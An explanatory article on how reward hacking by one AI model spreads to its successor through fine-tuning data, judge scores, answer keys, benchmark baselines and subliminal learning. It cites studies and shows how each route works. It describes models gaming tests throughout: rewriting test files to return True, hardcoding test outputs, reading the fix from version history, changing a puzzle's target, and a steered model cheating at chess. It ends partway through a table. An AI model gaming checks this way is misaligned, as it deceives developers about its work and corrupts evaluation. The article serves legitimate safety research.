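# How gaming by one AI model distorts the training and evaluation of the next

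## How one model's work becomes the standard for the next

A large language model first learns to predict text and then, in a second phase called post-training, learns to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. People once supplied nearly all the material for post-training by writing example answers, comparing pairs of responses and grading work, but existing models now do much of this. A developer that has an older model (the predecessor) will use it to write worked solutions, grade answers and draft tests for a newer one (the successor), and then judge the successor partly by whether it beats the predecessor's scores.

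Reusing an earlier model's results works well if those results are what they appear to be, but some aren't. Models trained to score well sometimes find ways to do so without doing the task. When nobody catches this, the error goes into whatever the developer builds on those results. Companies describe the reuse quite openly, but there is little direct evidence of how much cheating gets passed on through it.

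### Gaming a test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple task that a model can game. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers, using each exactly once, to reach the target. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, a correct answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The model writes its expression in solution.py, and the code in test.py checks it. The model can edit both files, so if it can't find the expression, it can instead rewrite test.py to return True for any answer and pass the test without solving the puzzle.

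Gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, means scoring well on a test or training signal by a shortcut its designers did not intend, without doing the task. Khalifa and colleagues define it with two quantities. For an arithmetic puzzle, the proxy reward is 1 if test.py returns True, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the expression equals the target and uses the numbers properly. An attempt counts as gaming when $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$. A few lines of code can compute the true reward for such a puzzle, but in most software work it depends on whether the model fixed what the user wanted fixed. No short script can check that, so developers train on the proxy.

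Overwriting the test is only one trick. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists others from coding tasks: deleting tests, writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases, exiting early with a status that signals success. Tasks outside coding have their own versions, because human approval and a grade from another model are proxies too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write the gap as

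$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ the response, $r^{\star}$ what the developers want and $\tilde{r}$ what they measure. Hard training on $\tilde{r}$ pushes a model towards responses where the two come apart. No intent to deceive is necessary. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, and an edited test file earns it as surely as a correct answer.

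### How models help to train models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a judge scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Developers often run SFT first to give RL a reasonable starting point.

Both methods can draw on another model. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, notes that the term originally had a narrower technical meaning, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and not only the text the teacher produced. This version is called logit distillation. A judge model is a language model that grades or compares other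 models' answers. Its verdicts can serve as an RL reward, a filter on training data, or a score in a published evaluation.

Cost explains much of the shift away from human work. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while a model's label costs less than a cent. The quality of models' work also improved. By Lambert's account, models became reliable enough to write and supervise training data only with the GPT-4 generation, and they now produce better examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than most human writers can at scale.

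### Four routes from predecessor to successor

In a hypothetical example, a company has a coding model, M1, and is building its successor, M2. The company ran M1 on 1,000 programming tasks, each with automatic tests. M1 wrote working code for 550 tasks, failed 400, and passed the other 50 by overwriting the tests. Nobody noticed the overwriting, so the company's records show 600 successes.

The company first uses M1's runs as worked examples to imitate. It throws out the 400 failures, keeps the 600 transcripts that passed, and fine-tunes M2 on them. Only 5% of M1's attempts were cheats, but cheats make up 50 of the 600 kept transcripts, or 8.3%. The filter did that: it removed the failures and left the cheats alone. If M1 solves a fraction $s$ of tasks honestly and games a fraction $g$, the contamination share (the fraction of the training set that consists of gamed examples) is

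$$\frac{g}{s+g}$$

and it climbs as honest successes get rarer. On a harder set of tasks, with $s$ at 10% and $g$ still at 5%, a third of the kept examples would be cheats. M2 would then learn to overwrite tests in the same way that it learns to write loops.

Developers commonly train new models on the successful runs of earlier ones. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers had a teacher model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks under each of three agent programs, kept the runs that earned the task reward, and trained a small model on the 40,820 that remained. Forethought's essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes AI companies mixing their models' successful runs into the training data of later models, so that habits can pass on without anyone choosing them. Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk update that the early training of its Claude Mythos Preview model included supervised learning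 on transcripts from earlier models. None of these sources shows that gamed runs got into the training data, but Khalifa and colleagues found that about 1% contamination can be enough to seed gaming.

Next the company uses M1 for labels and judgments. M2 writes several answers to each prompt, M1 picks the best, and training makes M2 more likely to write answers like those. Suppose M1 learned in its own training to treat the line "all tests pass" as the mark of a good answer. As a judge, it will then rate an answer containing that line above one that reports a failing test, and M2 will learn to write the line without seeing any of M1's 50 cheats. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a reward from an AI judge has the same blind spots as the judge. Still, the idea that a model that cheats will also reward cheating is a guess until someone tests it, since a model that has learned the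 trick might be rather good at detecting it.

Developers also routinely use one model to judge another's answers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese open-model project, describes how the new model wrote four answers to each prompt and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored them, mostly for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The developers then trained the new model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

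M1 can also supply the answer key, the stored reference answers or tests that decide whether a response counts as correct. Suppose the company runs M1's 600 accepted programs and records their outputs as the key. Fifty of the programs never worked, so their recorded outputs are wrong. An M2 that solved every task correctly would score 550 out of 600, about 92%, while an M2 that matched all of M1's outputs, including the 50 wrong ones, would score 100%. If the key is also used for RL rewards, training would reward M2 for reproducing M1's faults.

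Models increasingly write the answer keys used in practice. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes labs using models to look for wrong solutions that a task's tests accept, write stronger tests, and judge whether the new tests close the hole. In that audit, 61.9% of the model-written repair tests rejected the known correct solution. These were ordinary mistakes rather than gaming, but a wrong key has the same effect on an honest successor either way.

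Finally, M1's score becomes the score to beat. The company published 60%, but M1's score without cheating was 55%. If M2 never cheats and solves 58% of the tasks, it looks two points worse than M1 but is three points better. The company might shelve a good model, or it might keep training until M2 clears 60%, which M2 could do by overwriting tests. Developers constantly rely on such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes results throughout as better or worse than those of earlier Claude models. A baseline is whatever a new model is compared against, whether that is an older model's score, its answers, or an answer key or label set it produced.

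### Corrupted training and corrupted measurement

These examples show two kinds of harm. Corrupted training changes what the successor does, as when M2 learns to overwrite tests. The other harm is that corrupted measurement misleads people about the successor. M2 is a better programmer than M1, but the company thinks it is worse.

Training and evaluation can each be distorted without the other. When M2 honestly solved 58% of the tasks, M2 was fine, but the score it was compared with was wrong. The opposite would happen if the company trained M2 on the 50 bad transcripts but evaluated it with tests that M2 had no permission to edit. M2 would try to cheat, and the evaluation would correctly record a failure. Anthropic reported a similar case for Mythos 5.1. Some of its computer-use training environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and related gaming spread to environments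 outside the training set. The company found the problem in its own review and removed the environments from future runs. The problem came from the environments rather than an older model's data, but here too the training was flawed and the measurement was good enough to reveal it.

The remedies differ as well. Retraining M2 on clean transcripts can address its habits, but M1's inflated 60% has to be corrected separately.

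Judges and answer keys can distort training and evaluation at the same time. If the company rewards M2 with M1's flawed key during RL and then evaluates M2 with a key from the same source, M2 learns the key's errors in training and the evaluation counts them as correct. M2's score rises with every round of training, partly because M2 is learning to repeat M1's mistakes.

### Why the shortcut is hard to see

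The invented company kept M1's 50 cheats because passing the tests was its only criterion. Khalifa and colleagues filtered their own training data in the same way, which they describe as common practice, by keeping every transcript with a proxy reward of 1. A gamed transcript has a proxy reward of 1 by definition, so filtering with the same check that missed the shortcut lets gamed transcripts into the training data.

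More elaborate pipelines can have the same weakness. For LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning and most of the answers in the SFT data. The same model then rated each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only responses with full marks on all five. The filter is strict, and this setup is not evidence that gpt-oss-120b cheated. But a model that can't recognise an error when writing a response may well miss it again when rating that response, and Lambert points to research in which judge models favour their own output.

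Anthropic uses the same monitoring tools to watch RL runs and to filter SFT data. If the tools miss a shortcut while one model is training, they could miss it again when that model's transcripts become examples for the next. When Anthropic tested its RL monitoring on known cases of gaming, the monitoring caught most of them. One that it did not reliably catch was a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

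A developer who reuses a check loses most of the benefit of a second one. Suppose a check catches 90% of cheats. Two different checks this good let through only 10% of 10%, or 1%, if their misses are unrelated. The same check run twice lets through close to 10%, because most of the cheats that got past it once will get past it again.

### Leakage and model collapse

Inherited gaming is easy to confuse with two better-known problems. The first is benchmark leakage, which happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall what it should have worked out, so its score doesn't reflect how it would behave in comparable situations. Gaming, by contrast, is something the model does during the test. One precaution against leakage, which Anthropic uses for public alignment tests, is the canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find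 a test's files and keep them out of training. It doesn't stop a model from overwriting the test file on a problem it has never seen. Leakage and gaming can overlap. *Coding or Cheating?* concerns agents that try to recover the finished fix from the coding environment instead of reasoning their way to it. This involves a leaked answer, but it counts as gaming because the agent retrieves the answer during the task.

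The second is model collapse, a general loss of quality in models that train repeatedly on model output. Their output becomes less varied, rare facts and styles appear less often, and small mistakes build up. Lambert calls this an outdated worry, arguing that collapse mostly happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered output, and that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly for quality.

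Filtering training data for quality does little to remove gaming if "quality" means the score obtained by cheating. A gamed transcript can be fluent, varied and well organised, and it has a perfect score. M2 could improve on M1 in every respect that model collapse would damage and still inherit the habit of overwriting tests. Even a useless habit can be passed on this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) suggests that frequent goblin metaphors persisted across several models partly because rewarded outputs went back into SFT data.

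## Cheating copied from a teacher's worked solutions

In the most direct of the four routes, a new model (the student) imitates an older model's (the teacher's) worked solutions. The number of the teacher's cheats that end up in the training set depends mostly on how hard the tasks are, while the harm they do depends a great deal on the student.

### What the filter keeps

If a teacher solves tasks honestly at rate $s$ and games them at rate $g$, the contamination share, meaning the fraction of kept solutions that are cheats, is $g/(s+g)$. On easy tasks, with $s = 0.90$ and $g = 0.01$, the share is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. On hard tasks, with $s = 0.05$ and $g = 0.05$, it is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. The teacher cheats five times as often on the hard tasks, but the contamination share is about 45 times as high.

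Developers want hard tasks because a student learns little from easy ones, and they often let the teacher retry until something passes. Retrying raises the share of cheats among the passing transcripts, even though the teacher's behavior doesn't change. At the rates above, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, 900 easy and 100 hard, gives 829 passing transcripts on average, of which 14 (1.7%) are cheats. If the developer keeps trying until every task has one passing transcript, the hard tasks supply 100 of the 1,000 transcripts, half of those 100 are cheats, and the overall share rises to 6%.

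Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, work out the same quantity for maths problems. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a solution is correct and $\epsilon$ the chance that the check accepts an incorrect one, the share of bad solutions among those that pass is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

which is the earlier formula with $g = (1-\alpha)\epsilon$. They also had human experts regrade solutions that had passed the automatic check. Where two attempts were enough to get a passing solution, the experts rejected 28% of the passes. The figure was 35% where it took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models did the same regrading and found far fewer problems: in the hardest group, one rejected 24.4% and the other 12.6%. A developer who uses a model to estimate the damage may therefore get a number that is much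 too low. These were flawed solutions that happened to pass, such as lucky guesses, and nobody had tampered with anything. But a filter that looks only at the outcome can't tell a lucky guess from a rewritten test.

Teacher models do cheat in working pipelines. For *SWE-Lego* (2026), Tao, Chen and colleagues built training data for software repair by running a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on thousands of real and artificial bugs. They found that the model sometimes looked through the project's version history, which contained the fix. When they removed the history, the share of usable transcripts on 100 tasks fell from 31% to 30%, a difference of one task that could easily be noise. It could also understate how often the teacher peeked, since the teacher may have been able to solve some of those tasks without looking.

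Tao and colleagues also removed low-quality passing transcripts, including some where the teacher had modified the tests. This cut the set by roughly 3%, from about 14,600 to 14,100, and the student's score on a standard software benchmark rose slightly, from 40.4% to 41.0%. The score measures only how many bugs the student fixed. The benchmark runs blocked access to the version history, so they could not show whether the student had picked up that habit.

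A better-protected environment can reverse the filter's effect. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines coding agents in an environment hardened against such tricks. Agents tampered with the tests in 3.69% of runs, and those runs passed 47% of the time, against 60% for all runs. Keeping only the passes would lower the share of tampering runs to about 2.9%, so most of that share would remain. The share falls because hardening stops tampering from improving an agent's chance of passing, which lowers $g$ relative to $s$.

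### A training set with 1.2% cheats

The best evidence on how such examples affect a student comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who used Countdown puzzles that a model can pass either by finding the right expression or by editing the files that check it. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Without being told to cheat, o4-mini occasionally did so when it could not find an expression, for instance by rewriting the checking code to return True. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats.

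Khalifa and colleagues used eight small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. They first trained all eight with RL and no worked solutions. The reward consisted only of the proxy reward and a component for correct formatting. Six models got better at the puzzles, while the other two learned to cheat without being shown how. The researchers then took the six that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on o4-mini's solutions for five passes through the data, and ran RL again.

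| Model | RL alone | SFT on o4-mini's solutions, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | honest | gamed over 96% of puzzles |
| Qwen3-8B | honest | gamed over 96% of puzzles |
| Llama3.2-3B | honest | gamed under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | honest | gamed under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | honest | no sustained gaming |
| Llama3.1-8B | honest | near zero |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | learned to game | not in this comparison |
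| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | learned to game | not in this comparison |

In the two worst cases, the models hardly cheated right after SFT, so an evaluation at that point would probably have passed them. Cheating rose sharply during RL, within about 100 training steps for the quicker models and somewhat more slowly for the Qwen3 models. As it rose, the true reward fell. The models had been able to solve many of the puzzles honestly, but they stopped doing so.

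A handful of examples could have this effect because RL can only strengthen cheating if the model sometimes tries it. In these runs the model made eight attempts at each puzzle, and RL strengthened whichever attempts earned more reward than the others. A model that cheats on 1% of attempts will cheat at least once on about 8% of puzzles ($1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$). If it can't solve one of those puzzles honestly, the cheat is the only attempt that earns a reward, so training makes the model slightly more likely to cheat again.

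The table alone does not prove that the cheats caused the gaming, because SFT changes much else about a model. Proving that requires a student trained on the same solutions with the cheats removed. Khalifa and colleagues ran this control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while testing remedies, and its gaming stayed near zero throughout RL. For that model, then, fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples were enough to turn almost no cheating into almost constant cheating. They did not report the same control for Qwen3-8B.

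### The models that did something else

Llama3.1-8B was given the same cheats and the same RL but did not start cheating. Khalifa and colleagues speculate that something in its earlier training may explain this. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama3.1-8B is as big as the Qwen model that cheated almost every time. The smaller models also mostly didn't cheat, but they were trained differently. The researchers retrained all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, while for the larger ones they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of training method.

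Two of the models cheated without any help. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gamed about 60% of puzzles in its final evaluation, though it had never seen o4-mini's solutions. So a student trained on clean examples may still learn to cheat if the RL environment can be exploited. A developer who catches M2 overwriting tests also can't conclude that M2 learned to do this from M1, because M2 may have discovered it on its own, as these two models did.

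To test whether the resistant models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 solutions each, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest solutions with gamed ones. They trained three of the 3-billion-parameter models on each set. All three models started cheating earlier when the share of gamed solutions was higher. Llama3.2-3B ended up gaming about 80% of puzzles at every share. But with 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while with 10% or 20% they reached roughly 45% to 52%.

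In the main experiment, Llama3.2-3B was trained on 15,599 solutions, nearly 190 of them cheats, and gamed fewer than 20% of puzzles. In the 5% condition here, it was trained on 2,000 solutions, 100 of them cheats, and gamed about 80%. So the proportion of cheats seems to matter more than the number, though the main experiment also included far more honest solutions, which may be part of the reason the model gamed less. Earlier work on deliberate data poisoning had found that a fixed number of bad examples was enough regardless of dataset size. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their much smaller models need a higher concentration.

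With RL alone, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B gamed about 60% of puzzles, but after SFT on a set with 5% cheats it levelled off at 19%. If the two figures are comparable, the 1,900 honest solutions did more to discourage cheating than the 100 gamed ones did to encourage it. Training on contaminated examples can apparently make a model cheat less than training on no examples, at least if the model would cheat often under RL alone.

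The experiment did not test shares between 1.2% and 5%, and Llama3.1-8B was not among its three models. It does not establish a safe threshold or show whether a larger share would have changed the one large model that resisted.

### What the students copied

The students seem to have learned a particular trick as well as a general willingness to cheat. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting test.py, which o4-mini had also done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its own way to cheat, changed the problem instead of test.py.

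Both models received a puzzle with the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. The 7B model tried some combinations, gave up, and replaced the checking function with one that accepts anything. The 3B model calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. This compares only two models, and they differ in size, so it is suggestive at best. But it hints at a way to tell whether a student copied its cheating from its teacher or developed it independently, since copied cheating should follow the teacher's style.

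The copied habit also changed less with how the model chose its tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gamed 96.3% of puzzles when it always took its most probable next token and 85.0% when it sampled more freely. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the figures were 60.7% and 60.0%.

Khalifa and colleagues then looked for cheating on ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, and from a harder collection taken from the practice site LeetCode. The model had access to up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another model, gpt-5-nano, checked each solution that passed the visible tests and flagged those that copied values from the tests or returned a fixed answer. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

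On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that were flagged rose from 3% before this training to 38% after SFT and RL on the Countdown puzzles. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the two models that had cheated unprompted, it rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after SFT and reached 17% after RL. The rates on LeetCode were lower, between 10% and 14%, possibly because the problems are harder to game.

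In one exercise, the trained Qwen2.5-7B model had to write a function to find the largest divisor of $n$ smaller than $n$. The visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the right answer was 1 each time. The model wrote a function that returns 1 for every input and added a comment explaining that this makes the test pass. o4-mini had cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the checking code, so the trained model had picked up something broader than that trick.

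It is less clear how far the cheating generalizes. The HumanEval prompt has almost the same form as the Countdown prompt, with the same two files and a statement that the model earns a reward only if the test passes. A model might well connect that form with cheating and behave differently in a normal conversation. The comparison is also between stages of the same training, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from o4-mini's examples and how much from RL. Finally, the experiments cover only crude cheats that a model carries out in a single response, so they don't show whether a student would copy a subtler shortcut spread over a long task.

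### Teacher hacking

A student can go wrong by imitating an imperfect teacher, even one that doesn't cheat. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) describes a student that gets steadily better at imitating its teacher while getting worse at the task the teacher was supposed to demonstrate. The paper calls this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, with the teacher in place of the proxy reward.

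Detecting this requires knowing the right behaviour, which is unknown for most language tasks. Tiapkin and colleagues got around the problem by choosing one model, Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters), as an oracle whose answers were correct by definition. They trained a smaller teacher, T5-large, on a limited number of the oracle's answers, which made it a decent but flawed copy. The student, the even smaller T5-base, started with a little training on the oracle's answers and then learned only from the teacher, through logit distillation. The tasks included summarising news articles, translating from English to German and following instructions.

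With this set-up one can measure two distances throughout training. Let $p_s^{(k)}$ be the student's distribution over responses after $k$ steps, $p_t$ the teacher's and $\rho$ the oracle's. Teacher hacking occurs when, as $k$ grows,

$$\mathrm{dist}(p_s^{(k)}, p_t) \text{ falls while } \mathrm{dist}(p_s^{(k)}, \rho) \text{ rises.}$$

The researchers measured distance mainly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they disagree. They measured both distances on prompts the student had not trained on, which separates teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted student imitates its teacher well only on the training prompts, while a student that is hacking its teacher also imitates it well on new ones.

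In the main experiment, the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers to 200,000 summarisation prompts, going through the set 50 times. It moved closer to the teacher throughout. It also moved closer to the oracle at first, but then drifted away, so a plot of one distance against the other is U-shaped. The same thing happened in the translation and instruction tasks, and with other distance measures. One exception was when the researchers distilled T5-large into the much smaller T5-small. There the student also drifted slightly away from the teacher, which is ordinary overfitting.

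A real developer has no oracle, but can still measure the distance to the teacher, and Tiapkin and colleagues found a warning sign there. In healthy training this distance $D$ shrinks as a power of training time:

$$D(k) \approx C\,k^{-a}, \qquad \log D(k) \approx \log C - a \log k$$

That is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Teacher hacking appeared when the distance began to fall more slowly than the line predicted. This slowdown is an imperfect sign of hacking. In one experiment, the researchers kept the total number of answers the same but used fewer prompts, with several answers to each. The student's distance to the oracle grew, while its distance to the teacher hardly changed.

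Fresh samples prevented the problem. When the teacher wrote new answers for every pass through the prompts, or the student wrote them and the teacher supplied its probabilities, both distances kept falling. Fresh samples seem to help because they vary. A fixed set contains one answer to each prompt, and after 50 passes the student has closely fitted that answer's quirks. New answers have different quirks, which tend to average out, so the student has to learn what the answers have in common. Consistent with this, two or three stored answers per prompt worked better than one. With only 10% of the training batches made from fresh student answers, the distance to the oracle stopped rising, and with 50% the problem disappeared.

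In practice, this is quite reassuring. One to three passes through a fixed dataset did no harm, and developers can stop well before 50. The models were also small and of an older design. But fresh samples won't fix the problem of o4-mini's cheats, because they help by bringing the student closer to the teacher's actual behavior, including any cheating. If the teacher overwrites tests 1% of the time, about 1% of its fresh samples will show it doing so.

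### When the teacher scores the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. The method is now a standard part of post-training for leading open models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. It avoids training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers and worked well in the experiments on teacher hacking, but it has its own failure mode.

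The score works token by token. Given everything written so far, $h_t$, the teacher states how probable it finds the token $y_t$ that the student chose next, and the training signal is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, then $A_t = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, $A_t$ is about −1.39, and it becomes less likely. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, point out that this makes the teacher a reward model in all but name. A student can then game it like any other reward.

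In one run on competition maths, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to its teacher's 39.3%. In another, Qwen3-4B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. It learned this behaviour even though its teacher's own responses hit the limit only 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

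The problem existed before training started. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by the teacher's score. In the successful pairing, higher-scoring responses were shorter and more often correct. In the failed one, the top-scoring tenth were almost never correct, and they were much longer and more repetitive than the rest. Such responses were rare at first, but training made them common. The loss curves looked as smooth as in the successful run, so a developer watching only those would have missed the problem.

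*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible explanation for why a teacher would favour text it wouldn't normally write. A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, so if a sentence has already appeared sixteen times in a row, the most likely continuation is the same sentence again. The teacher doesn't normally start such a loop, but once the student has started one, the teacher gives every repeated word a high probability. In one case the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

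Yu and colleagues tested this by giving both models loops of different lengths. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. When the teacher had to continue the student's loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. Over a training run, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. The student also learned little from positions where it agreed closely with the teacher. Training only on the 60% of positions where the two models agreed most raised a student's maths score from 6.87% to 7.18%, while training on the 20% where they disagreed most raised it to 14.58%.

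Both studies found ways round the problem. Cui and colleagues used two simple ones. When they ignored responses that hit the length limit, the student recovered from its collapse and average accuracy rose by about 3 points with the same teacher. When they gave the student some SFT first, it rarely produced loops, so there were few for the teacher to reward. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, check the teacher against the correct answers. They average $A_t$ over a whole response and drop the response if the teacher on balance favours a wrong answer or disfavours a right one. This improved average maths accuracy by about 5 points over the standard method.

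All these experiments used small models, and the failures they found were repetition and wrong answers. None included a test file that a model could overwrite, so it is unknown whether on-policy distillation passes on a teacher's cheating. In Cui and colleagues' successful runs, training mostly made the student better at problems it could already solve occasionally. After sampling more answers from the original student and checking by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve, though they designed that search to favour this conclusion.

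If cheating works the same way, a student that never overwrites tests is unlikely to learn to do so from a teacher's scores alone. A student that occasionally overwrites them could start doing it much more often under a teacher that assigns the move high probability. The second opinion used by Gan and colleagues would not help if it came from the same tests, because an overwritten test would still pass. The SFT that keeps a student out of loops is the same kind of training that taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat, so the source of the SFT examples matters a lot.

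## Cheating passed on through data that looks clean

A careful company could discard the 50 of M1's 600 accepted transcripts in which M1 overwrote the tests, and train M2 on the other 550. Khalifa and colleagues did roughly this with o4-mini's puzzle solutions, and the student model they retrained hardly ever cheated. But their student was a Qwen model, not closely related to its OpenAI teacher. When teacher and student start from the same model, as they might if one company builds both, the student can pick up the teacher's habits from text that shows no sign of them.

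### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy came to love owls too. The effect also appeared when the first model wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

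The numbers have nothing to do with owls, but the instruction changes the model's internal state, which slightly changes which numbers it is likely to write. A copy that learns to write the same numbers tends to undergo the same internal change, and so becomes fond of owls too. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traced the signal to the few tokens where teachers with different biases would have written different things. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

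### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates. If the student starts with the same weights that the teacher had before acquiring its trait, one small training step towards imitating the teacher, on any input, does not move the student away from the trait and nearly always moves it slightly closer.

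The core of the argument is short, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set it out in symbols. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared starting point. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs used for imitation respond to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and a small step to reduce that difference changes the student's weights by

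$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number, the step size. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, take the inner product of the two:

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's change was one small training step that made cheating more likely, then $\Delta$ points in the direction that increases cheating fastest, and to a first approximation the student's step can't reduce cheating.

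A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, can illustrate this. Its tendency to cheat is $a$, and the number it writes is $a + b$. Training raises the teacher's $a$ by 1, so the number it writes also goes up by 1. A student trained to copy only that number raises both weights by half a point, and so acquires half of the teacher's added tendency to cheat. A student built differently, which writes $b - a$, matches the higher number by raising $b$ by half a point and lowering $a$ by the same amount, so it becomes less inclined to cheat. The shared start matters because it gives each weight the same function in both models.

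The theorem covers only one small training step, but real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen point out that once the teacher has moved far from the starting point, a student may be able to match its outputs by changing weights unrelated to the trait.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked what happens over a whole training run. Their small image classifier had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs that meant nothing. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same initial weights to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit in training but classified 55% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

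On average, the student's training steps moved it only slightly towards the teacher's skill at recognising digits. On a scale where 0 means two directions are unrelated and 1 means they are the same, the alignment between the steps and the direction that improved digit recognition averaged 0.0075. But the alignment was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects accumulated. When the researchers removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, while it went on imitating the spare outputs as well as before. A developer would struggle to use this method against unnoticed cheating, because it requires a measure of that cheating.

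How much of a teacher's mistake passes to its student depends on the network. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. In small convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, practically none of the confusion passed on. $J\Delta$ is small in this case because the change that caused the confusion barely affected how the network responded to digits. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student made the mistake about 40% as often as its teacher. For M1, the corresponding question is whether the changes that make it overwrite tests also affect what it writes about everything else.

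### Chess cheating learned from lists of numbers

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting closer to gaming a test than the experiments with owls and digits. A model plays against a chess engine and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the state of the board.

They made their teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat with a steering vector rather than through training. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations while it runs. They tried many small variations of the vector and adjusted it towards those that produced more wins and more serious cheating. The steered model tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

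This teacher continued lists of numbers with the steering still on. The researchers kept 100,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators and trained three unsteered copies of the model on them by logit distillation.

| Model | Games in which it cheated or tried to |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% |
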